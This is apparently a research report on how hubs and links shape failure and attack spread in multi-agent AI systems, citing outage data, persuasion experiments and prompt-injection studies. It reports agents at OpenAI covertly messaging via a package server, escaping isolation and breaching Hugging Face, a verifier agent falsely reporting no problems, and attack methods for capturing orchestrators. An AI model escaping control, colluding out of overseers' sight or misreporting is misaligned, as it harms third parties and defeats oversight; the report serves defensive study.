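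Vote counting can also be a common cause. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), three models listed the hazard statements on official web pages about nine chemicals. On chemicals with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once, after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them left out a statement.

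Tunctürk and colleagues then calculated how the system's failure rate depends on shared errors and on faults in the vote. With neither, they estimate a failure rate of 3.5% to 6.1%. Assuming that all of the best model's failures are shared raises the upper end to 7.1%. A vote that fails 5% of the time raises the whole range to 8.3% to 10.8%, which removes most of the advantage over using Gemini alone. Shared errors look less important here partly because the calculation counts a failure as shared only if it affects all three models. The shared part therefore can't exceed the best model's failure rate, which is very low. This definition leaves out cases where two weaker models make the same mistake and outvote the best one.

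### The outages of September and November 2026

Companies often plan to switch to another model provider if their usual one fails. On 3 September 2026, three major providers had overlapping outages. The causes and times below come from the companies' own statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Stated cause | Timing (Pacific Time) |
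|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | An infrastructure problem | Ended by 9:16 a.m. |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | A routing error | About 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis | Some services disrupted for about three and a half hours |

Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, though Google had not confirmed an outage when Walker wrote. Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* that SpaceXAI apologised for an outage that affected its "compute partners" as well as Grok, so the Memphis outage reached beyond SpaceXAI's own products. But no public information confirmed a common cause for the three outages. CircleID's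 *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they were a coincidence or came from a shared dependency that outsiders couldn't see.

A rough calculation shows why coincidence is hard to rule out. Suppose each service is down 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year. If the outages were independent and spread evenly over the week, all three services would be down together for an average of one hour every 114 years. If the outages all fell within the same 40 hours of the week, when traffic is heaviest and engineers make most of their changes, the average would be one hour every six or seven years. The 1% is invented, but the comparison shows that keeping the same working hours can make an overlap almost 18 times as likely, even without shared equipment. Customers of one provider may also have moved to another and overloaded it, as in *ContinuityBench*, though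 none of the companies gave this as a cause.

More outages followed in November, this time at banks, airlines and email services. Many people blamed attacks by AI agents, but *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, and United Airlines cited a technology problem. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had halted flights across the United States, said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Microsoft blamed a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity.

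Software patching was the explanation for most of the outages, which otherwise appeared unrelated. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, described them to Walker as cascading failures, a decades-old problem, and doubted that AI-written code was to blame. Microsoft's outage fits the load model well because its servers had lost capacity while traffic was rising, and the traffic overwhelmed them during recovery. Downdetector, a site that collects reports of outages, received nearly 6 million from the United States in seven days, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

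The threat of attack may still have contributed indirectly. Experts told Walker that institutions are rushing to fix their software because AI models can now find and exploit flaws so quickly, and that hurried changes can cause outages. When the software runs a shared service, a bad fix can cut off all of its users at once.

### A package server at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, one of the company's shared servers both crashed from overload and came under the control of AI agents. OpenAI was training and testing agents in isolated environments, and in some of these the agents could install software from an internal package server called Artifactory. Most of the agents were not supposed to communicate with one another. On 12 May, one of them left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. Other agents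 discovered that they could leave messages there too, and began using the server as an unofficial message board.

By 4 July, the volume of the agents' activity had made the server unavailable. OpenAI's staff removed exposed credentials, tightened access and rebuilt the server by 8 July. The rebuild also erased the message board, and the agents created a new one the same day.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside investigation behind these figures covered only 7 to 13 July. The figures therefore describe the rebuilt board and don't show how many agents caused the overload on 4 July.

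OpenAI intended most of these agents to have no links in the message graph, and the package server to be a hub only in the dependency graph. But the agents created message links themselves, and the server became the hub of both graphs. An engineer who mapped only the permitted messages would have missed this.

The overload caused OpenAI a few days of work on one internal service. The compromise of the same server did far more damage. Agents had gained administrator access to it in late June, before the outage, and they found new ways to misuse it after the rebuild. The server could reach the internet, so they could use it to get out of their isolated environments. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and ran their own code on 41 production servers there, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin,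 2026). Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to part of the cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on its products.

The outage was also a symptom of the misuse, and staff had seen earlier signs of it. One team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the board, but Sabin reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the board existed or how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the server and let the tests resume.

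## What does control of a hub give an attacker?

A hub is valuable to an attacker because of its links to other agents, which are useful only as long as those agents trust it. An attacker who controls a hub therefore has good reason to keep it running. Percolation theory models an attack by deleting the node and all its links, which describes an outage well but not this kind of attack.

Staff soon notice if the support desk's orchestrator crashes, but an attacker who controls it can let the desk run normally and change one refund in a thousand. The workers carry out the changed instruction because it looks like all the others. Every measure from the percolation experiments would show an undamaged network, with all agents working, the giant component complete and the paths as short as before.

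Control of a hub also gives the attacker access to the hub's information. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), which examines data leaks from teams with an orchestrator, notes that only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system, including which other agents exist. An attacker who compromises the orchestrator sees every request instead of a single worker's tasks, chooses which worker gets which data, and can rewrite the results before they leave the team.

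The star layout helps the orchestrator hide its lies, because workers that never message each other can't discover that it has given them different instructions. Even a worker that notices a strange instruction can't be sure whether it is an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) defines Byzantine agents to include both those that make honest mistakes and those that lie on purpose for this reason.

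Misplaced trust can do harm even when the compromised agent isn't a hub. In a run described in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator asked one agent to change the permissions on a file and another to verify the result. The first agent did so, but the verifier followed a planted instruction, gave everyone access to a different file, and reported no problems. The orchestrator relied on that report and never checked the second file.

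### A model of persuasion

How much a trusted agent that lies can influence the other agents depends on how readily they change their opinions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people in a group influence each other's opinions.

Each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1, such as its confidence in a particular wrong answer. It starts with a prior view, formed before it hears from anyone else. In each round, it mixes that prior view with its own latest opinion and its neighbours' opinions:

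new opinion = γ × prior view + (1 − γ) × [α × old opinion + (1 − α) × neighbours' average]

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, the weight it always gives to its prior view, and α is its memory, or resistance to changing its latest opinion. The neighbours' average can give more weight to neighbours the agent trusts more.

Suppose a team has six agents, one of which is an attacker whose opinion is always 1. The five honest agents start at 0, give their prior view a weight of 0.2, keep no memory and trust all their neighbours equally. An honest agent's new opinion is then 0.8 times the average opinion of its neighbours.

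If the attacker is at the centre of a star, it is each honest agent's only neighbour. The honest agents' opinions reach 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 after one round and stay there.

In a fully connected team, each honest agent hears from the attacker and four other honest agents. The honest agents all have the same opinion *x*, which settles where

x = 0.8 × (1 + 4x)/5, so x = 0.16/0.36 ≈ 0.44.

If the attacker is at the edge of a star, only the honest agent at the centre hears it. Let *c* be the centre's opinion and *e* the opinion of the other four honest agents. Then

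c = 0.8 × (1 + 4e)/5 and e = 0.8c,

which gives c ≈ 0.33 and e ≈ 0.26. The average over all five honest agents is about 0.28. (Abedini and colleagues include the attacker in the average, which raises the three results to 0.83, 0.54 and 0.40.)

Only their stubbornness protects the honest agents here. If they gave their prior view no weight, they would all end up at 1 in every layout, and the attacker's position would affect only how long that took.

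Adding honest agents protects the team unless the attacker is at the centre. The last column below shows the same calculation for a team the size of the support desk.

| Attacker's position | Honest agents' average, team of 6 | Honest agents' average, team of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fully connected team | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Edge of a star | 0.28 | 0.02 |

In the team of 101, an attacker at the edge has little influence because the centre also listens to 99 honest agents and gives all 100 equal weight. If the centre gave half its weight to the attacker, the honest agents' average would rise from 0.02 to 0.47.

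### Six agents and one liar

Abedini and colleagues then tested teams of six agents that ran on real language models. Each team discussed a multiple-choice question for ten rounds, and each agent reported how likely it thought each answer was. Half of the 200 questions tested common sense. For the other half, the agents had to choose which of five tools would suit a request, given only the tools' names. The attacker received a random wrong answer, with instructions to defend it as its own view and argue against anyone who disagreed.

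The researchers measured the attack success rate on questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. The rate is how often an honest agent began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. Averaged over six models, it was 0.65 with the attacker at the centre of a star, 0.33 in a fully connected team and 0.24 with the attacker at the edge of a star.

The order of the results matches the model's prediction. The results are close to 0.80, 0.44 and 0.28 partly by luck, because those figures depend on the chosen weight of 0.2 and measure average confidence, not the share of answers that change. If every agent switched to the wrong answer once its confidence in it passed 0.5, the hand-worked example would give success rates of 100%, 0% and 0%.

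The advantage of the centre varies a great deal between models. These are averages of the published results for each model:

| Model | Centre of a star | Fully connected | Edge of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

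With GPT-5 mini, moving the attacker from the edge to the centre made it about 14 times as successful. With Ministral, the smallest of the models, the attacker did well in every position. Some correct answers also became wrong without an attacker, up to 14% with Ministral and up to 6% with the other models.

The attacker's success also depended heavily on the instructions given to the honest agents. In half of the tests, the researchers told them to be extremely agreeable and to shift most of their confidence towards any neighbour that gave a reason. In those tests the attacker succeeded 80% of the time from the centre and 31% from the edge. When the honest agents were only moderately agreeable, the figures were 51% and 17%. The second pair is probably a better guide to ordinary teams, since few developers would tell their agents to give in so easily.

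These tests also show a limit of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which more agreeable agents always give an attacker more influence. In fully connected teams running on GPT-5 mini, the attacker succeeded only about 3% of the time against highly agreeable agents, compared with 16% against moderately agreeable ones. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern. This is probably because the agreeable agents followed the majority, which was honest. Agents at the edge of a star have no majority to follow when the attacker is at the centre, because they hear only from the attacker.

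The equations explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' opinions when fitted to all ten rounds. When fitted to the earlier rounds and used to predict the last three, they explained 77% to 97%. That is a fairly easy test, because opinions had usually stopped changing much by then.

In one exchange, an attacker at the edge of the network spread a lie through the honest agent at the centre. The team was asked to send a text message and check the balance of a messaging account. The right tool was called "SMS_v2", but the attacker argued that this obvious name was a trap and that the real tool was "petFood". The central agent changed its answer after one round, the other four honest agents followed in the next, and the team kept the wrong answer until the end. If the central agent had crashed instead, the other four would have relied only on their own answers, which were right.

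A skilled liar can also do serious damage in a fully connected team, which has no hub to capture. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained an attacker to stop three honest agents from agreeing on a number. All four agents could message one another. The attacker lowered the share of games that ended in agreement from 46% to 14%.

In a star network, an honest agent at the centre can protect a team even when nearly all the other agents are malicious. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, tested stars of seven agents, six of them malicious. On a safety task, the agents' final answers were 94% accurate when the honest agent was at the centre and 34% when it was at the edge. On mathematics, the figures were 87% and 74%. This is weak evidence, because each task had only ten questions and weaker models played the malicious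 agents.

Zheng and colleagues compare their results with a classic limit from distributed computing, under which a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. A team with one orchestrator can't rely much on that limit, because the limit assumes that every member can message every other and so depends only on how many are compromised. The support desk's orchestrator is less than 1% of its agents, but every message passes through it.

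### Overturning a convention

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested the value of hubs in much larger networks. They simulated 10,000 agents that had already settled on a convention and measured how many committed agents were needed to overturn it.

The agents play the naming game. Two linked agents meet, each says one of two words, such as "tall" or "short", and they succeed if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and uses them to choose its next word. Running a language model for every meeting would cost too much, so the simulation used tables that give the probability of each word for every possible memory. An earlier study had extracted these tables from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

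At the start, the ordinary agents remember only meetings in which both agents said the established word. The committed agents always say the other word. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives medians over the four models and 11 pairs of words, with each word in turn as the established one.

| Position of the committed agents | Very unequal network | Nearly equal network |
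|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The network with large hubs is harder to overturn than the one whose agents have nearly equal numbers of links when attackers hold random positions, and easier when they hold the best positions. This resembles the classic result for removing nodes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the network with large hubs also has more links, an average of 8.6 per agent against 4.8, and for most of the models, populations with more links were harder to overturn from random positions.

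The hubs' advantage seems to come almost entirely from how often they speak. In these simulations, each meeting takes place on a randomly chosen link, so an agent's share of link ends is also its share of the conversation. In the very unequal network, the best-connected 2.6% of agents have about 16% of all link ends. The least-connected 34.9% also have about 16%, as does a random 16% of agents on average. In the nearly equal network, the three corresponding groups each have about 13%. An attacker therefore needs roughly the same share of the conversation whichever agents it controls, but in the very unequal network it can get that share with 260 hubs, compared with 1,600 random agents or 3,490 poorly connected ones.

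This match is between medians, and individual conventions varied widely. The mean critical share at the hubs was 9.0%, more than three times the median, so some conventions were much harder to overturn. Others needed very few committed agents. With Llama, 32 or fewer out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the less favoured word in six of nine pairs. The 3% figure therefore can't be used as a safety margin for any particular system.

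The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The order of the three positions is more likely to stay the same, since it held for all four models and every pair of words, apart from some ties.

Passaro and colleagues point out that this attack doesn't require taking over any agent. An attacker could instead place stubborn agents in well-connected positions. On an open platform such as Moltbook, an agent might get such a position just by being very active.

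### What the attacker has to know

In both main experiments, the researchers choose the attacker's position. The attacker in Abedini and colleagues' study knows nothing about the network's layout, and Passaro and colleagues rank the whole network by degree before placing the committed agents. The results therefore measure how much an attacker gains from controlling a hub, but not how hard it is to find or take over one.

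Finding the hub of a star is easy, because a compromised worker exchanges messages only with the orchestrator. In larger networks, an attacker can find hubs more easily by following links. *How to efficiently destroy a network with limited information* (2014) studies attacks that pick a node at random and then remove one of its neighbours. In the earlier example of 10,000 nodes with 100 large hubs, a random node has a 1% chance of being a hub, while a random neighbour of a random node has about a 34% chance.

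An attacker who can see part of the network can do better still. In *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* (2020), the attacker looks at a few nodes at a time and attacks the most central one. As the number of visible nodes grows, this strategy quickly becomes almost as effective as attacking with a full map. In the 10,000-node example, a random sample of 100 nodes includes a hub 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 includes one 95% of the time.

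Partial knowledge of the hubs also helps an attacker sabotage a network. *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* considers a power-law network with an exponent of 2.5, which holds together under almost any random loss. If the attacker knows each of the best-connected 1% of nodes with a probability of only 0.2, removing about 25% of the nodes breaks the network apart. An attacker who knows all of that 1% needs to remove only about 7%.

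An attacker needs to know less about a network to exert control through it than to break it up. Breaking it up means removing most of its hubs, and the attack can fail if it misses the largest one, as a simulated attack on a 6,470-node model of the Internet showed. An attacker who controls just one hub can send false instructions to every agent linked to it.

Keeping an agent team's layout secret offers only weak protection. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reports that outsiders could reconstruct the layouts of several kinds of team with accuracy scores above 0.89 out of 1.

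An attacker who knows where a hub is may still be unable to reach it. Attackers often get in through ordinary agents that read text from outside the system, and a company can guard one orchestrator much more closely than 100 workers.

### From opinions to tasks

The agents in both experiments could rely only on their own views and what other agents told them. Agents that carry out tasks often have other evidence, as when a coding agent runs a test or a refund worker looks up the order. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, good evidence acts like a stronger prior view, so a lying hub should have less influence over facts that workers can check.

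A compromised hub probably has more influence over which tasks workers do than over which facts they believe. A refund worker may know whether an order exists, but it usually has no prior view about which order it should handle next, so it cannot tell when the orchestrator sends it the wrong one. It therefore puts almost no weight on its own view, and the attacker can choose which order it handles.

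An orchestrator that combines the workers' results can also ignore them all and return any answer. Abedini and colleagues' attacker, at the centre of a discussion, had to persuade the other agents one at a time. A hostile orchestrator's success rate on the team's final output could therefore be close to 1, well above 0.65, unless someone checks the answer.

Workers can also matter more in task teams. In a discussion, an agent at the edge is only one of many that can influence the central agent. In a team that divides up the work, only one worker may have handled a given part, so the orchestrator has no other report to compare with that worker's. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes orchestrators that accept a single agent's result without checking it, and finds this pattern in 78 recorded runs, or 53%. The category may be too broad, though. In the example run,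 the orchestrator didn't accept another agent's result, but planned four searches, carried out none of them and answered from memory.

A compromised orchestrator can affect every part of the work, while a compromised worker can usually damage only its own part. But that part may be the valuable one, such as paying refunds.

A compromised worker may also be able to turn itself into a hub. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Show-Up Attack* on 188 tasks, with a supervisor and nine other agents all running on 2026 models. One agent tried to get the supervisor to involve it in work outside its role. The supervisor often sent it whole tasks, which it passed on to the right agents before reporting back. Most of the tasks still succeeded, so a company that watched only its success rate could easily miss the new hub.

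## How does a compromise spread from one agent or tool to the rest?

An attacker who gets in through an ordinary worker can do more damage if that worker passes harmful content to another agent that acts on it or passes it on. How far a compromise spreads therefore depends on how many agents each compromised agent can reach and how often the harmful content survives each step. Network scientists worked out how these two quantities affect the spread of diseases and computer viruses, and found that the hubs that protect a network from random losses also make it easy to infect.

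### When the harm stays local

Many attacks stop at the first agent. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* describes tests of two existing attacks that had succeeded in 37% to 77% of attempts against single agents. Against teams built with three common frameworks, neither attack ever produced a harmful action such as deleting a file. In one team, a deceptive pop-up fooled the agent that browsed the web, but its instruction never reached the agents that could have carried it out. (The teams also faced an easier test, because clicking on the pop-up was enough to count as a failure for a single agent.)

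The same researchers then designed attacks for each team's layout and tried them in 20 scenarios on two real applications. The attacks failed in three scenarios. In two of these, the planted text ended up only in a saved file that no agent read again. In the third, the exposed agent took in mostly numbers, such as share prices, which left little room for instructions. Harm stayed local in all three because the next agent never received usable text.

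### The spreading threshold

Let T be the probability that a compromised node passes the harmful content along a given link and compromises the node at the other end. In a randomly joined network, a node reached along a link has kappa − 1 other links on average, so each newly compromised node compromises about T(kappa − 1) more. The compromise can spread widely if that number is greater than 1, or

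T > 1/(kappa − 1).

*The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) derives this threshold by treating each link as open with probability T. An outbreak then reaches exactly the nodes connected to its starting point by open links. The calculation is nearly the same as for random loss, where the giant component disappears once a fraction 1 − 1/(kappa − 1) of the nodes has failed. The two thresholds add up to 100%, so the more random failures a network can withstand, the lower the value of T at which a large outbreak becomes possible.

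In the example of 10,000 nodes with 100 large hubs, random failures have to remove 97% of the nodes to break up the network, and anything that passes along more than about 3% of links can spread widely. If the same number of links joined random pairs of nodes, there would be no large hubs, and that threshold would be about 34%.

Newman's equations also give the size of a large outbreak. For the 10,000-node example:

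| Chance of passing along each link | Two-link nodes compromised | Hubs compromised | Whole network compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No large outbreak | No large outbreak | No large outbreak |
| 5% | 2% | 71% | 3% |
| 10% | 7% | 97% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | Nearly all | 16% |

At 5%, a large outbreak reaches only about 300 of the 10,000 nodes, but these include 71 of the 100 hubs. Even above the threshold, many outbreaks die out early. The two middle columns also give the chance that an outbreak starting at that kind of node becomes large. At 10%, an attacker who gets in through a two-link node starts a large outbreak 7% of the time, compared with 97% for one who gets in through a hub.

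The same reasoning applies to the support desk, although its single hub rules out the threshold formula. If one worker is compromised and T is 10%, the harm stays with that worker nine times out of ten. Otherwise it reaches the orchestrator, which then compromises about ten of the other 99 workers.

That calculation assumes the orchestrator exposes every worker to the harmful content. An orchestrator that gives each task to only one worker spreads much less. Newman considers a network in which the chance of passing something along any particular link is inversely proportional to the sender's number of links. Nothing can spread widely in such a network, however unevenly the links are distributed, because each compromised node passes the content to at most one neighbour on average, and sometimes that neighbour is the one it came from.

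Shared memory removes this protection, because one harmful note can reach every agent that reads the memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that shared memory makes a compromise harder to undo. If an operator replaces the compromised agent but keeps its notes, the new agent may soon be compromised too.

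### Infections that keep coming back

In Newman's model, a node that has had the disease can't catch it again. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) studies nodes that recover but can be infected again at once. This is closer to the case of a worker that an operator restarts without fixing the weakness that let the attacker in.

Records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000 were hard to reconcile with the standard theory of epidemics. Under that theory, a virus should either die out quickly or infect many machines, unless its spreading rate happens to be just above the threshold for sustained spread. Yet surviving viruses typically lasted six to 14 months and infected only a tiny share of computers, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of a virus's first appearance.

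Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infections on scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million nodes and found no threshold at all. Their network had an average of six links per node, and the share of nodes infected at any time was roughly

2e^(−1/(3λ)),

where λ is the rate of infection along a link divided by the rate of recovery. With λ = 0.1, about 7% of nodes are infected. With λ = 0.05, the share drops to about 0.25%, but the infection persists. Halving the spreading rate therefore reduces the number of infected nodes by a factor of nearly 30 without getting rid of the infection.

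The threshold disappears only in networks that can grow without limit. Any real network has a finite kappa and therefore a threshold, though it may be very low. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, notes that Newman's formula is exact for tree-like networks, which have almost no loops. The formula may not be exact for small teams of agents, which often have many loops.

### Protecting hubs

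A protected node keeps working but can't be compromised or pass on harmful content. If T is 10% in the 10,000-node example, preventing a large outbreak would take about 7,050 protected nodes chosen at random, but only 72 if they were all hubs.

Hubs matter so much because a third of all links lead to a hub. An outbreak therefore soon reaches them and can then spread along each hub's 99 other links. Most randomly chosen nodes have just one onward link, so protecting 100 random nodes raises the threshold only from 2.95% to 2.98%.

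Real protection is imperfect, but it can still help a lot at the hubs. If a filter on each of the 100 hubs stopped 80% of the harmful content sent to it, the threshold would rise from about 3% to 14%. Putting the same filter on 100 random nodes would have almost no effect.

*BlindGuard* (2025) reports a small case of this in a team of agents connected in a star. An automatic defence mistook the honest agent at the centre for an attacker and cut its outgoing links, which stopped the false content from spreading because every route ran through the centre. An operator couldn't leave a working orchestrator cut off for long, though, because it sends instructions to the workers over the same links.

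### From an exposed agent to a privileged one

The experiments with real agents are much smaller, following an attack through a handful of agents. They show that an attacker doesn't need a large outbreak if the attack reaches an agent with valuable permissions.

*OMNI-LEAK* tests a team of three agents: an orchestrator, an agent that queries a staff database, and an agent that sends email. The attacker can write to a public table in the database but isn't allowed to read the private one, which holds staff identity numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when working for an authorised user, so the attacker plants text in the public table and waits for an authorised user to ask an ordinary question. The private data leaks only if all three agents go wrong. The database agent has to fetch the data, the orchestrator has to ask for it to be sent out, and the email agent has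 to send it.

The researchers tested five models from 2025, with 3,000 runs each. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the data about once in every 4 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew how it was organised. o4-mini leaked it once in all 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

Sonnet 4's resistance depended on the set-up. In a version without the email agent, the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table, and a team of Sonnet 4 agents leaked it about once in 78 questions with the smallest database. With Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, the original attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. The stronger model gave poor protection here because it read only summaries by GPT-4.1 mini, which had reworded the planted instruction in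 a way that hid its purpose.

Even a low rate can matter when many people use the same team. If one question in 500 causes a leak and 100 employees each ask one question a day, the chance of at least one leak within five days is about 63%. This assumes that every question leads the database agent to the planted text.

The attacks designed for each team's layout in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* had a harder target, an agent that could run commands on the computer but took messages only from other agents. The attacker could plant text only in web pages or files that another agent would read. The researchers tested three frameworks, five layouts, three models and two kinds of goal, with 50 runs of each combination. The success rate ranged from 40% to 78%. These are averages of the published results for each layout:

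| Layout | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Star | 64% |
| Tree | 61% |
| Ring | 57% |
| Chain | 54% |
| Mesh | 51% |

The order fits the idea that hubs help harmful content spread, but the differences are modest. The choice of model mattered slightly more, with averages from 50% for GPT-4o to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current teams.

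The attacker's knowledge of the team's layout affected the attack's success more than the layout itself did. When the attacker spread the planted instructions without knowing the layout, the success rate for causing harmful actions was mostly below 10%. This may explain why earlier attacks seemed so harmless against teams. A company that tests its agents only with attacks designed for single agents could easily conclude that they are safe.

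The attacks succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios (85%) on the two real applications, a research assistant and a trading system. The attacker could revise each attack up to ten times and needed four rounds on average, so the 85% is not the success rate of a single attempt.

### Do more links help or hurt?

Studies disagree about whether dense connections make agent teams safer. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, found that they do. Their main tests used teams of five or six agents running on fairly small open models. In each test, they replaced the messages on one channel (a link in one direction) with plausible but false information, then counted the tasks that the team had previously got right and now got wrong.

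In a customer service task, agents decided whether to approve refunds, exchanges and repairs, and each saw only the records its role required. Corrupting one channel succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh, where every agent can message every other. Nothing contradicts a false record from the database agent in a chain, whereas other agents in a mesh have received the true record and can pass it on. When all the agents saw the same question and debated the answer, corrupting a channel worked at most 7% of the time on average.

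*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found, by contrast, that dense networks were more vulnerable to attack. Its agents answered a question, then revised their answers over several rounds after reading their neighbours' answers and reasons, while one or more attackers argued for a false answer throughout. In some well-connected networks, a single attacker reduced accuracy from 95.03% to 66.80%. Bias and openly harmful content spread much less, because the honest agents tended to resist them together.

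The drop to 66.80% is weaker evidence than it seems that density makes networks less safe. Yu and colleagues report it for a star, and an ordinary star has no more links than a chain of the same size, but much shorter paths. They also found that networks were safer when agents were further from the attacker on average, and that distance predicted safety better than the usual measures from graph theory. Short paths may therefore explain much of what they attribute to density.

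Other studies do support a link between density and the spread of falsehood. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), false claims spread least in rings, more in fully connected networks and most in scale-free ones, where hubs passed them to large parts of the network. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) repeated the *NetSafe* attack on a system that recommends products. More connections generally helped the harmful content spread, but adding links sometimes slowed it.

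The disagreement arises mostly because the two studies give the attacker control of different things. Li and colleagues corrupt one channel, and adding links reduces that channel's share of the total, from a quarter in a chain of five agents to a twentieth in a mesh of five. Yu and colleagues corrupt a whole agent, and adding links lets that agent lie directly to more of the others. In a chain it can lie directly only to the next agent, but in a mesh of five it can send the same lie to all four others.

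As in the experiments with lost messages, extra links help when they give honest agents a second source. They help much less when no agent can check the attacker's claim. For example, if the customer service team's database agent were compromised, it could send the same false record to every agent in the mesh, and none of them would have the true one. The epidemic formula leaves out the benefit of a second source, because it assumes that one contact is enough to infect a node and that healthy neighbours offer no protection.

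The two experiments on routes through a team also gave different results for chains. In *MESA*, the chain and the ring were the weakest of the main layouts, but in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* the chain was one of the safer ones. The attacker in *MESA* could corrupt any channel, including the last one before the decision. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, the attacker started at an exposed agent, and the instructions had to survive every step to the target. An instruction has more chances to be lost in a long chain, but the final agent has no way to check what arrives.

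The safest layout can depend on the task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often agents completed harmful tasks. On one set of computer tasks, a single agent completed 4.5%, a star 9.1%, a mesh 13.6% and a chain 15.9%. On a set of web browsing tasks, the single agent completed 10% and the mesh completed fewer, mainly because it refused 78% of them at the planning stage.

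Differences between channels within a team can matter as much as differences between layouts. In the customer service task, a fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. Li and colleagues tried to identify the dangerous channels without attacking them, and found that what a channel carries was a much better guide to its importance than its position. When they ranked channels using only the graph, the top 10% covered 16.9% of successful attacks, little better than the 15.5% for a random choice. They then added tests that measured how much accuracy fell when they removed each channel or replaced its messages with empty filler. With these tests included, the top 10% covered 33.9%, close to the 39.6% that a perfect ranking would have covered.

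### Compromised tools and libraries

A tool server can compromise many agents even if they never exchange messages. Jing and colleagues point out that an agent often reads a tool's description before using the tool, so a malicious description can influence an agent that never calls the tool. At the support desk, a compromised ticket server could send harmful text to all 101 agents at once. No spreading threshold applies to this first step, because the server is already connected directly to each of them.

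Software libraries and registries can reach even more agents. Three incidents show different ways in.

The first involved postmark-mcp, a third-party tool server that let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark. In September 2025, the company Koi Security reported that the first 15 versions had worked normally, but that the next one secretly copied every email to an outside address. People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, and Koi estimated that around 300 organisations were using it. The agents kept sending email correctly, so nothing seemed broken. Checking the server once, before installing it, would not have revealed the later change.

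The second was a flaw at a host, Smithery, in the system it used to build its customers' tool servers. The security company GitGuardian described the flaw in October 2025. Its researchers had obtained a credential that gave them control of more than 3,000 hosted servers, regardless of how secure each server was on its own. Smithery fixed the flaw, and GitGuardian knew of no attacker who had used it.

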